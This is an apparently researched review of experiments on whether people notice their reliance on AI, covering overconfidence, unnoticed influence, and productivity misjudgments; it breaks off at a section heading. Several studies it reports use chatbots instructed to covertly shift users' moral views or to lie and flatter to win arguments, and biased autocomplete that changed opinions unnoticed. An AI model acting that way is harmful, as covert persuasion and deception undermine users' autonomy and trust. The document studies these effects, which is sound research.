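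In experiments 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Each cell below gives the figure without AI, then with it.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% / 6% | – |
| 1b | No | 44% / 3% | – |
| 2 | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
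| 3 | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4, advice shown automatically | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| 4, advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Experiment 2 also measured confidence. Without payment, people who had no AI were 30% confident on average and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence nearly matched their accuracy. People with AI were 76% confident and got 10% right. This effect is far larger than any in the LSAT studies. It also agrees with Shaw and Nave's finding that people with a chatbot were more confident and stayed about as confident when it was wrong.

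Payment helped a little. In experiment 2, it reduced how often people consulted the AI from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions and raised the share they got right from 10% to 17%. But it raised "I don't know" answers among people with AI by at most 6 percentage points. The researchers had predicted that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often and that AI would weaken this effect. They tested for the weakening in three experiments and found no evidence of it in any of them.

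People with AI would have lost 36 to 39 cents over the six questions under the payment rule, and people without it would have lost 3 to 8 cents. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people think they know enough to respond. The rise in confidence could explain the result without any change in the threshold. A person who thinks an answer is 76% likely to be right should give it, because the payment rule makes answering worthwhile above 50%. Unaided people already had a low threshold. In experiment 2, those who could win or lose money were 38% confident on average, yet they answered four out of five questions.

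Participants' 76% confidence may not have been unreasonable, since they had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three got Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right about the rest. Somebody used to models like these might sensibly expect a chatbot to name the right colour for the uniforms in *Bend It Like Beckham*. So the experiments show that people don't notice when questions go beyond an AI's knowledge, which is a real danger.

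The drop in correct answers is also partly due to the scoring. The researchers accepted "a car" for Monica's vehicle, and green, brown or blue for the colour of a cartoon turtle. Someone without AI who guessed "a car" was therefore marked right, while someone who copied the AI's more specific "Fiat 500" was marked wrong because the car was a Toyota. Some of the 28% that people got right without AI must have been easy guesses, so the AI probably replaced less real knowledge than the fall to 10% implies.

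### A step missing from a plan

When AI advice leaves out something important, there is no false statement for people to spot. Colombatto and colleagues studied such omissions with their event-planning task, in which people wrote plans for a work retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. The advice came from GPT-4, but the researchers had deleted an important step from each of its plans. They offered $10 for the most complete plan and warned participants that AI systems can make mistakes.

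In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice. The deleted step appeared in 15% of the plans by people who asked for advice and 30% of the plans by people who didn't. But people who ask may be worse planners to begin with. The second study is a better test because it randomly assigned 300 people to get advice or not. The researchers deleted three steps per plan, and people with the advice included 18% of them, compared with 25% for people without it.

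So most people would have left these steps out anyway, and the advice made them somewhat more likely to do so. But it also made their plans more complete. Plans written with the advice covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for those written without it. (ChatGPT did the scoring in both studies.) Colombatto and colleagues see the missing steps as a sign that people did not check the advice thoroughly. This is plausible, especially as a quarter of the plans in the advice group were very similar to the AI's text. But the researchers didn't ask participants whether they thought their plans were complete.

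They did ask how confident people were in planning each event, before and after they planned it. They report that advice boosted self-confidence, but this is based, as described earlier, on a slightly weaker link between the two ratings among people who got advice. The averages were no different, so this was not a general boost: people who started out unsure ended up a little surer than they would have been without advice, and people who started out sure ended up a little less so. In the first study, by contrast, self-confidence rose more among people who declined the advice. Advice did raise people's confidence in the AI in both studies.

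The first study also suggested that AI advice disrupts calibration, because people who asked for advice and felt more confident beforehand produced slightly less complete plans. When the researchers assigned the advice at random, more confident people instead wrote more complete plans, and the advice made no detectable difference to that relationship.

### People who underestimated themselves

People can also underestimate how well they will do. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic, most of them with an LLM assistant, and then take a six-question test without it. Every group scored higher on average than it had predicted, by 0.53 questions after practice with the ordinary assistant and by 0.93 after practice without AI. The differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

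Participants were also better at telling which of their answers were right. The average AUC ranged from .70 to .76 across the groups, compared with about .62 on the LSAT problems. However, Maier and colleagues had to leave out nearly half of the sample because those participants got all six questions right or all six wrong.

These results are evidence against the idea that using an AI generally gives people an inflated view of what they can do alone. They are consistent with the finding that people overrate AI-assisted answers, because people answered the test questions without AI. How well people judge their answers also depends on the task. People often know when they have got lost in a fraction problem, but the wrong options on a law-school test can look as good as the right one.

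### Do people take credit for what the AI knows?

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) proposes a single explanation for such findings, which he calls metacognitive decoupling. He argues that AI improves what people produce faster than what they understand, and that because people judge their ability by what they produce, their view of their ability rises faster than their understanding. Koch presents this as a working model and says that the direct evidence comes from only a few kinds of task.

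The LSAT studies fit one part of Koch's account. In the second study, people with ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher than people without it and estimated their scores 3.5 points higher, so their estimates rose about as much as their scores. Koch also says the gap between estimated and actual scores widens with AI, but the gap didn't widen in that comparison.

The studies offer little support for the claim that people mistake the AI's ability for their own. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants in the first study how many problems they could solve without AI. The average answer was 11.64 before the task and 11.61 after it. Both estimates are probably too high, since unaided people averaged 9.45, but solving 20 problems with ChatGPT did not raise them. Colombatto and colleagues likewise found that advice on planning two events did not affect people's confidence about planning a later one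 alone. However, Koch cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was removed.

### One cause or several?

A simpler explanation for the LSAT overestimate is that people thought too highly of ChatGPT. After the task, they guessed that it would have got nearly 18 of the 20 problems right by itself, when it averaged 13.65. (The spread of the guesses implies that a few people gave impossible answers above 20, but the average was similar in the groups with no sign of such answers.) They judged how they compared with ChatGPT well, putting their own AI-assisted score about one point below its score when the true difference was 0.7.

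They had also expected this before they began, with an average forecast of 15.96 out of 20. After they had worked through all 20 problems, their average estimate was half a point less accurate. Too much faith in the AI would also explain the high confidence about films.

It can't explain why people without any AI overestimated their LSAT scores just as much. Either the two groups made different mistakes that happened to be the same size, or both mistook plausible answers for right ones. The second seems more likely to me, but that is a guess, so the comparison with the film questions is useful.

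Without AI, people knew that they were guessing about the turtle, because a gap in memory is easy to notice. When the AI filled that gap with a plausible answer, they no longer had this warning that they might be wrong. On the LSAT problems, people had little warning even without AI, because the wrong options already looked plausible. A missing step in a plan is also hard to notice, because the plan still looks finished.

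On this view, AI harms people's awareness most on questions where they would otherwise have noticed that they didn't know the answer. None of these experiments tested that directly. Researchers could do so by giving the same people both kinds of question, with an AI that is equally accurate on each. They could also tell some participants how accurate the AI is, to see how much of the overconfidence comes from overrating it. Any overconfidence that remained would have another source, such as the plausibility of the answers.

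## Do people know how much they rely on AI?

The most direct test of awareness would compare people's estimates of how much they used an AI with a log of their actual use. None of the experiments below does quite that. Some ask for estimates in advance, some ask which source helped, and some ask what people would have thought without the AI. Most find a gap between what people report and what happened, but the gap doesn't always mean that people were unaware.

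### How often people turn to a chatbot

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 people in the United States. The tasks were very simple, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist or writing a thank-you message. Each had an easy and a harder version, and people could do even the harder ones alone in under five minutes.

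In the first study, 498 people each did four tasks with an optional GPT-4o chat window below the answer box. Others only read the tasks and chose whether they would prefer to do each one alone or with an AI. In the second study, 600 people guessed how long the tasks would take with and without AI. Then 1,001 people did the tasks, and some of them, chosen at random, had to use the AI.

| | What people expected | What happened |
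|---|---|---|
| AI use, all tasks | 33% | 47% |
| AI use, easy versions | 20% | 38% |
| AI use, harder versions | 46% | 57% |
| Time per task without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time per task with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by using AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People guessed fairly well how long they would take alone, but using the AI took twice as long as they expected, mostly because they had to write a prompt. The AI made people 10 seconds slower on the easy versions, and the overall saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance.

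The figures on how often people use AI are harder to interpret, because the "expected" rate is really a stated preference. Somebody may prefer to add 27 and 56 in their head but still paste the sum into a chat window that is already open. Yu and colleagues also counted a single prompt as AI use, even if the person was only curious or checking an answer they had already worked out. These explanations may not account for the whole gap, since on five of the tasks about 2% of people said they preferred to use AI, but 21% to 54% of those who did the tasks used it.

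The researchers also measured preferences and behaviour in different groups of people, because stating a preference might have changed what people did next. The comparison shows that people as a group use AI more than they would say they prefer to. It can't show whether most people underestimate their use slightly or a few underestimate it badly. It also doesn't show that anyone lost track of their use, because the researchers didn't ask the 498 people afterwards how often they had used the chatbot. Most of them could probably have remembered, since there were only four tasks.

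The third study tested whether experience corrects these mistakes. People who had to do the first two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had to do the first two alone. A control group, which filled in a personality questionnaire instead of doing the first two tasks, used AI about as often as the people who had worked alone, so the early AI use caused the difference. It also made people less likely to agree that the easy tasks were faster without AI, although on average they were.

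Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which using AI leads people to use it more and to judge its benefits less accurately. Their evidence covers only a few minutes, and they acknowledge that people may just have kept doing what they were already doing. An unnecessary prompt also wasted only about ten seconds. The habit would matter more if people also turned to the chatbot for questions it gets wrong.

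### Which source changed their minds

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, compared what moved people's opinions with what people said had helped them. They asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing an AI summary of customer reviews, and again after seeing four actual reviews. The order of the summary and the reviews varied. The researchers measured each source's influence by how far the rating moved towards it. At the end, participants ranked the sources by helpfulness.

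Participants ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but Wang and colleagues report that the summary had the larger influence in about 27% to 28%. They call this "unrecognized reliance".

The true figure may be higher. In the published breakdown, the summary was the stronger influence in about 28% of cases where people ranked the reviews higher. Any cases where people correctly ranked the summary higher should be added to that, which could bring the total to about 39%.

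People ranked the more influential source first in about two thirds of cases, which is about as often as they would have by always putting the reviews first (61% to 72%). They had some awareness, since they tended to rank a source higher when it had influenced them more, but the correlations were weak (between .22 and .25 in size).

The main problem with this evidence is that a source can be influential without being helpful. Suppose Ravi reads a glowing AI summary and raises his rating by two points, then reads four reviews that agree with it and doesn't change his rating. By the researchers' measure, all the influence came from the summary. Yet Ravi could reasonably say that the reviews helped more, because they gave him reason to believe the summary. In this experiment, the AI summaries also influenced people much more when they came first. The comparison was an unplanned, exploratory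 analysis as well.

What people say about an adviser is a poor guide to how much it influences them. Jones and colleagues found that people's ratings of their advisers did not match their behaviour.

### What they would have thought without the advice

In an early experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked people about influence more directly. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each participant one of its answers and a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or pushes a stranger into its path.

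The advice shifted people's judgments in both versions. For pushing the stranger, it changed which judgment the majority held. Yet 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice, while only 67% thought this was true of the other participants.

The 80% is weak evidence by itself. Suppose 50% of people would approve of the sacrifice without advice, 60% after advice in favour and 40% after advice against. Either way, the advice changes the minds of only one person in ten, and the other nine can truthfully say it made no difference.

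Krügel and colleagues had a better test because they assigned the advice at random. Without the advice, the group advised for the sacrifice and the group advised against it would have judged about alike. If participants knew how the advice had affected them, the two groups should also have given similar accounts of what they would have thought without it. But these accounts still differed according to the advice, and when the advice came from ChatGPT, they differed about as much as the actual judgments did. In the version with the stranger, participants did partly allow for the influence of a supposed human adviser.

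This is good evidence that people as a group underestimated the influence, though some may have said "I'd have thought the same" because they didn't want to seem easily led. The analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 participants, because the researchers had planned to exclude anyone who could not correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. People who forgot the advice were probably less affected by it.

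*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) extended this work to 1,925 people and other kinds of decision. ChatGPT's advice influenced people much as an expert's did, but it did not change some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

In a newer experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgments and four with a chatbot that had no such instruction. Only the first chatbot changed their views, and the change was larger two weeks later. Participants did not notice that it was trying to persuade them, and they rated the two chatbots equally convincing. The equal ratings are better evidence that participants were unaware of its influence, since people can miss an adviser's motives but still know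 that it changed their minds.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Influence may be harder to notice when an AI never openly gives advice. In an experiment led by Maurice Jakesch, more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions for continuing their sentences favoured one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph supporting that side. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

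*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports that most participants did not think the assistant had affected their argument. When the assistant supported their opinion, 34% thought it had "inspired or changed" their argument, compared with about 20% when it opposed their opinion.

These percentages are too low only if the assistant influenced more people than said so. If a quarter of people would have agreed with the assistant anyway and half agreed after using it, it changed the position of only a quarter, roughly the share who said it had influenced them. The people who disagreed with the assistant also accepted fewer of its suggestions, so they may have been right to report less influence. Without an estimate of the true effect, these figures, like Krügel and colleagues' 80%, can't show that people were unaware of being influenced.

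In a larger follow-up, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) tested whether people noticed the slant. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the work when a journal published it in March 2026. People's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not realise its suggestions were biased. This does not show that they missed the change in their own views, but people who think the suggestions are neutral have little reason to wonder whether their views have changed.

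### Developers who thought AI made them faster

The best-known evidence about how people think AI affects their work comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

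Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. Before the study, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts who made predictions before the results were known also wrongly expected a saving, with economists predicting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

This study comes closer to a direct test of awareness than the studies of easy tasks, because the same people did the work and then estimated the AI's effect. The developers' overall impression also conflicted with the times they had recorded themselves. But each developer did about 15 tasks of different lengths and never did the same task both with and without AI, so an average slowdown of 19% would have been hard for any one of them to notice. A developer who realised this might have answered "I can't tell", but the developers' estimates stayed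 close to what they had expected at the start.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones, although both results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

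Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of researchers at Anthropic. Kwa bases the estimate on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

A developer who says today that AI makes them faster is probably right, but the first trial still shows that developers can be wrong about the effect by about 40 percentage points without noticing. METR could not find another study that compared people's estimates with a field experiment on the same people, so nobody knows whether the gap has shrunk as the tools have improved.

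Developers seem to have some idea of where AI helps. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the second trial and estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. People may be able to tell which tasks suit AI while badly misjudging how much time it saves, which resembles the difference between discrimination and calibration.

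### When people did notice the influence

In one recent experiment, people's reports of how much a chatbot influenced them did rise with its actual influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people with some investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The participants then discussed the ranking with a chatbot built on GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. The researchers had assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings, and it argued for that ranking as if it were its own opinion.

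For half the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to details such as their job, age, household and values, while the facts about the companies stayed the same. This personalisation raised the share of people who changed their ranking, from 35.0% to 59.2%. It also raised their ratings of how much the AI had influenced them, from 4.46 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale. It had no detectable effect on how correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy they found the AI. Users therefore had some awareness of the added influence, but a company that checked only whether they liked the advice would have missed it.

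Less experienced investors also reported more influence from the AI than experienced ones (5.14 compared with 4.29). They moved somewhat further towards the AI's ranking too, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. These results don't fit the idea that the people most easily swayed are the least aware of it.

Their awareness was far from complete. People who started out disagreeing most with the AI moved furthest towards it, but they did not clearly report more influence than people who had agreed with it from the start. (Some of those who already agreed may have felt that the AI strengthened their view, which is a kind of influence that a ranking can't show.)

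Rahman and colleagues suggest that awareness alone may not protect people, since participants recognised the influence and still changed their choices. The experiment can't settle this, because participants rated the influence only after making their final choice, when it was too late to resist. Changing their choices also wasn't necessarily a mistake, as the researchers had picked three companies that people could reasonably rank in any order.

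The set-up may explain why people noticed more here than in the other experiments. The screen showed each person's first ranking next to the AI's, the AI openly argued for its own, and the researchers asked directly about influence. In the other experiments, the shoppers had to compare two sources and say which was more *helpful*, and the people writing about social media may not have thought of the suggestions as advice. Nobody has compared the effects of these differences in a single experiment.

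### What surveys can show

In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software professionals. Many described LLMs as a routine part of their work. Some said they turned to an LLM before reading the documentation or asking a colleague, but that they still checked its output.

These people clearly know that they use LLMs a lot. But the researchers had no record of their work to compare with their answers, so the survey can't show whether they check the output as often or as well as they think. The researchers also aimed to collect a range of experiences, not to estimate how common they are. A questionnaire of this kind can't count the people who over-rely without knowing it, because they will answer "no" as sincerely as people who don't over-rely.

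What people report about their reliance can also depend on how they are asked. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) followed 43 software engineering students who used AI throughout a term-long team project. Written comments and focus groups revealed that students had handed their judgment over to the AI, which survey questions with fixed answers had not shown. Students described letting the AI make more and more decisions until they were stuck with code they had created but could not understand, which made them depend on it even more.

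So people can recognise that they relied too much on an AI, at least in hindsight and when it has caused them problems. A student whose project happened to work would have had less reason to notice. The researchers again depended on students' own accounts, so they can't say how many relied heavily on AI without realising it.

Asking for numbers does not solve the problem. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the typical answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording, and two questions that should have produced matching answers did not. Respondents also put the gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown at about that time. (They were mostly different people doing different work, and value is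 not the same as speed.)

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and lowered their estimates to be more realistic, but they may have overcorrected. Seven people claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

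Records of what people did can replace some of this guesswork. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff. An LLM estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time people spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which the researcher treats as a rough upper limit. This method doesn't rely on anyone's memory, but its results depend on the LLM's guesses about how long the tasks would have taken without AI, which nobody measured.

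As a more demanding check, METR's survey report suggests asking people what it would take for them to give up their AI tools for a month, then taking the tools away from some of them. People would have to think harder about how much they rely on AI if they might have to manage without it.

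## Why do people fail to notice wrong reliance?

People may not notice their mistakes with AI advice because they never learn whether the advice was right, because it looks more reliable than it is, because they lack the knowledge to check it, or because they mistake what the AI told them for something they already knew. All four explanations have some experimental support, but most of the experiments measured how people respond to advice or how confident they are, not whether they noticed a mistake. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. This would also leave mistakes unnoticed, but the term doesn't explain why people don't scrutinise the answer.

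### Missing feedback

Jones and colleagues tested whether people can tell good advisers from bad ones when nobody tells them the right answers. In each of four preregistered experiments, participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it goes down). In the first two experiments, participants got 49% of the questions right, about what guessing would give.

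They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was an LLM for everyone except some participants in the fourth experiment. It had instructions to argue for a particular answer, and to lie if that helped. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer. Only some participants saw the right answer after each conversation.

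The table shows the share of people whose final answer to the fifth question matched the adviser's, grouped by the adviser's record on the first four.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, LLM adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

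Rates were lower in the third experiment because participants had answered the fifth question correctly and with high confidence (95% on average). In the first two experiments, they had been very unsure of the answer.

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference to how often people followed the advice. In the third experiment, people followed the always-wrong adviser somewhat more often than the always-right one, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .35).

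With feedback, people quickly learned which advisers to trust, but this didn't help them recognise wrong advice. Averaged over the two advisers, they followed wrong advice about 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without. In the third experiment, the 67% who followed the good adviser gave up a right answer, because the adviser was wrong on that question. It is reasonable to follow an adviser with a perfect record, but feedback on past answers won't reveal the next mistake of an adviser that is usually right.

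Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and is lost rather than gained. The fourth experiment fits this conclusion, since people gave in to the LLM 83% of the time when it first disagreed with them, which left little room for trust to grow. The third fits less well, since people followed the always-right adviser much more often when feedback showed that it was right (67%) than when it didn't (38%).

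### Why a bad record was hard to see

The design of the experiments helps explain why people without feedback did not notice such a bad record. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each participant had been confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two. An always-wrong adviser and an always-right one would therefore both agree with two of the participant's answers and argue against the other two.

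In the second experiment, people gave in to the always-wrong adviser in 53% of these early disagreements, and to the always-right adviser in 83%. They could judge the advisers only by their own final answers, which the advice had influenced. If they did so, and kept their answers whenever an adviser agreed, the always-wrong adviser would have seemed right about 3.1 times out of four, and the always-right one about 3.7 times.

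People's ratings of the advisers partly reflected the difference in accuracy. At the end of the second experiment, people rated how often the adviser had said something incorrect, on a seven-point scale. The always-wrong adviser averaged 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0, although people had followed both about equally often. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, people rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, although 61% of them had accepted its last answer.

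Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have had some awareness of the adviser's quality that was too weak to change their behaviour. But they acknowledge that, because people gave the ratings after all five conversations, the ratings may only reflect how often people remembered disagreeing with the adviser. Even people who realised that the adviser was often wrong couldn't tell why. With feedback, they thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong adviser had made honest errors (5.7) and that somebody had told it to mislead them (5.9).

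Ordinary users might be better than these participants at noticing bad advice. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, with simpler kinds of advice, in which people learned how good an adviser was without feedback. In one, people could notice that an adviser's guesses at historical dates were far off. In everyday life, people's confident beliefs are also probably right more than half the time, so a chatbot that was always wrong would contradict them often enough to look suspicious. This would not help people notice a chatbot that was wrong only about things they didn't know.

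### Were people more trusting of AI than of other people?

In the fourth experiment, some of the advisers were other participants. People's final answers matched the LLM's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include questions on which the adviser agreed with them from the start. On the fifth question, where the adviser always disagreed with their initial answer, the rates were about 71% and 48%.

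Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in LLMs, but the LLM, GPT-5, may have just argued better. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% of theirs. The human advisers were crowdworkers. The researchers randomly assigned them an answer to defend, and about half the time it was the opposite of their own. The researchers didn't tell people what kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those with the LLM guessed correctly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether people would follow a chatbot over a person who knew the subject.

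### Misleading cues

Without feedback, people have to judge an answer by how convincing it looks, and wrong answers can look convincing. In the third experiment, people followed the wrong advice on the fifth question 42% of the time when the LLM argued for it in a conversation, compared with 17% when they saw only a one-line recommendation.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell from the text of an answer whether it is right. They collected answers from three LLMs, including GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4o, and recorded the model's confidence in each one, meaning the probability it assigned to that answer being right. Chatbots don't normally display this number. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

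People could barely tell the models' right answers from the wrong ones. Their AUC, the measure of discrimination from the LSAT studies, was between .59 and .60, where .5 is chance. The models' confidence scored between .75 and .78. So each model contained useful information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong, but its explanations did not include this information.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This mistake is easier to excuse, because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, and someone used to better answers had no reason to expect that. But the choice of questions doesn't excuse how poorly people distinguished the models' correct answers from their incorrect ones.

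A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. Others gave no reasons, only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was .54 with long explanations and .57 with no reasons.

Both figures are low partly because the researchers attached phrases such as "I am sure" and "I am not sure" to answers regardless of the model's actual confidence. These phrases strongly affected how confident people were, so they would have misled people about as often as they helped. Still, a long explanation gives a reader much more reasoning to check, and these readers got nothing from it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality. (Tone may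 mislead people too: in Jones and colleagues' conversations, flattery was associated with more success in persuading them.)

### When checking takes the same knowledge as answering

Better cues help only if people can act on them. Steyvers and colleagues also looked at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" came with doubtful answers. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in these cases, but their own final answers were no more accurate, because they didn't know the right answer when the model was wrong.

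An older explanation of the Dunning-Kruger effect also applies to AI advice. Judging one's own performance takes much the same skill as doing the task, so people who lack the skill also can't see that they lack it. *Consumer empowerment and self-assessment of empowerment* notes that Dunning and colleagues called this a "double curse". Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe together usually asks because they don't know, so they can't tell whether the reply is wrong.

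Participants added little to the model's advice on the multiple-choice questions. They gave the model's answer 82% of the time. In the other 18% of cases, the model had been right 39% of the time, compared with about half the time overall, so participants had some sense of which answers to doubt. But their own answers in those cases were right only 33% of the time. They therefore rejected a right answer in about 7% of all cases and corrected a wrong one in about 6%.

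Jones and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing true and false arguments among people with different levels of confidence. They pooled the first conversations from all four experiments with the last ones from all but the third, and estimated how often the LLM would persuade people who disagreed with it.

| Confidence in first answer | Person wrong, LLM argues for the truth | Person right, LLM argues for a falsehood |
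|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

Unsure people accepted true and false arguments equally often. Confident people resisted arguments against their answer much better when they were right than when they were wrong. This suggests that those who were right knew something that helped them find the flaw in the false argument. But even they accepted it more than half the time.

General background in the subject didn't seem to help. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability got more questions right at first, but they were no harder to persuade. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found no clear evidence that people with more self-rated knowledge of a topic were better at judging the model's answers. Neither study is a good test of real expertise, since very few participants had much. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder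 to persuade.

People can sometimes check an answer without the knowledge needed to produce it. Someone who couldn't write a legal brief can look up whether a cited case exists, and someone who can't program can see that a program crashes. If people miss errors like these, lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

### Borrowed knowledge

Someone who thinks they already knew an answer has no reason to ask whether the source was reliable. Most of the evidence that people mistake outside information for their own knowledge comes from studies of internet searches. In 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments in which people considered questions such as how a zipper works. Half looked up the answers online, and the researchers gave the other half the same answers directly. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help.

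The people who had searched the internet rated themselves higher than those who had not. Both groups had received the same information, so the difference came from the searching itself. In follow-up experiments, searching raised people's ratings even when it produced nothing useful. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the basic effect in four experiments. However, *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on how well doctors judge themselves, notes that findings of this kind have not always replicated.

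The topics in Fisher and colleagues' ratings were unrelated to the searches, so these experiments show that searching makes people feel more knowledgeable in general, not that people mistake a particular answer they found for one they already knew. Ward (2021) came closer to testing for that mistake in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*. In one of Ward's experiments, described in PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, people saw 50 earlier questions and 20 new ones, and had to say whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. People who had used Google were worse at this than people who had used Wikipedia, and more likely to attribute what they had found online to their own memory.

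This comes close to testing whether people are aware of their reliance, because they have to say which answers came from the tool. Nobody seems to have repeated it with a chatbot. In a partly comparable study, *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 people do two learning tasks with different kinds of LLM assistance. People using a standard assistant learned the least but still thought they understood the material well. They may have mistaken the assistant's knowledge for their own, but a clear explanation from any source can also make people feel that they understand something.

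In the LSAT experiment described earlier, by contrast, solving 20 problems with ChatGPT did not raise people's estimates of how many they could solve alone. This may be because a chatbot's reply looks like a message from somebody else, so people remember its source more easily than the source of a fact they found in a quick search. If so, people should be more likely to claim the AI's ideas as their own when it completes their sentences, though this is a guess.

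Mistaking a tool's knowledge for one's own may also do little harm if the tool is always available, according to the review of doctors' self-assessment. A doctor who overestimates what they know by heart can still look things up. But if the tool is sometimes wrong, the doctor may remember its error as their own knowledge and see no need to check it.

### Why rejected advice is even harder to notice

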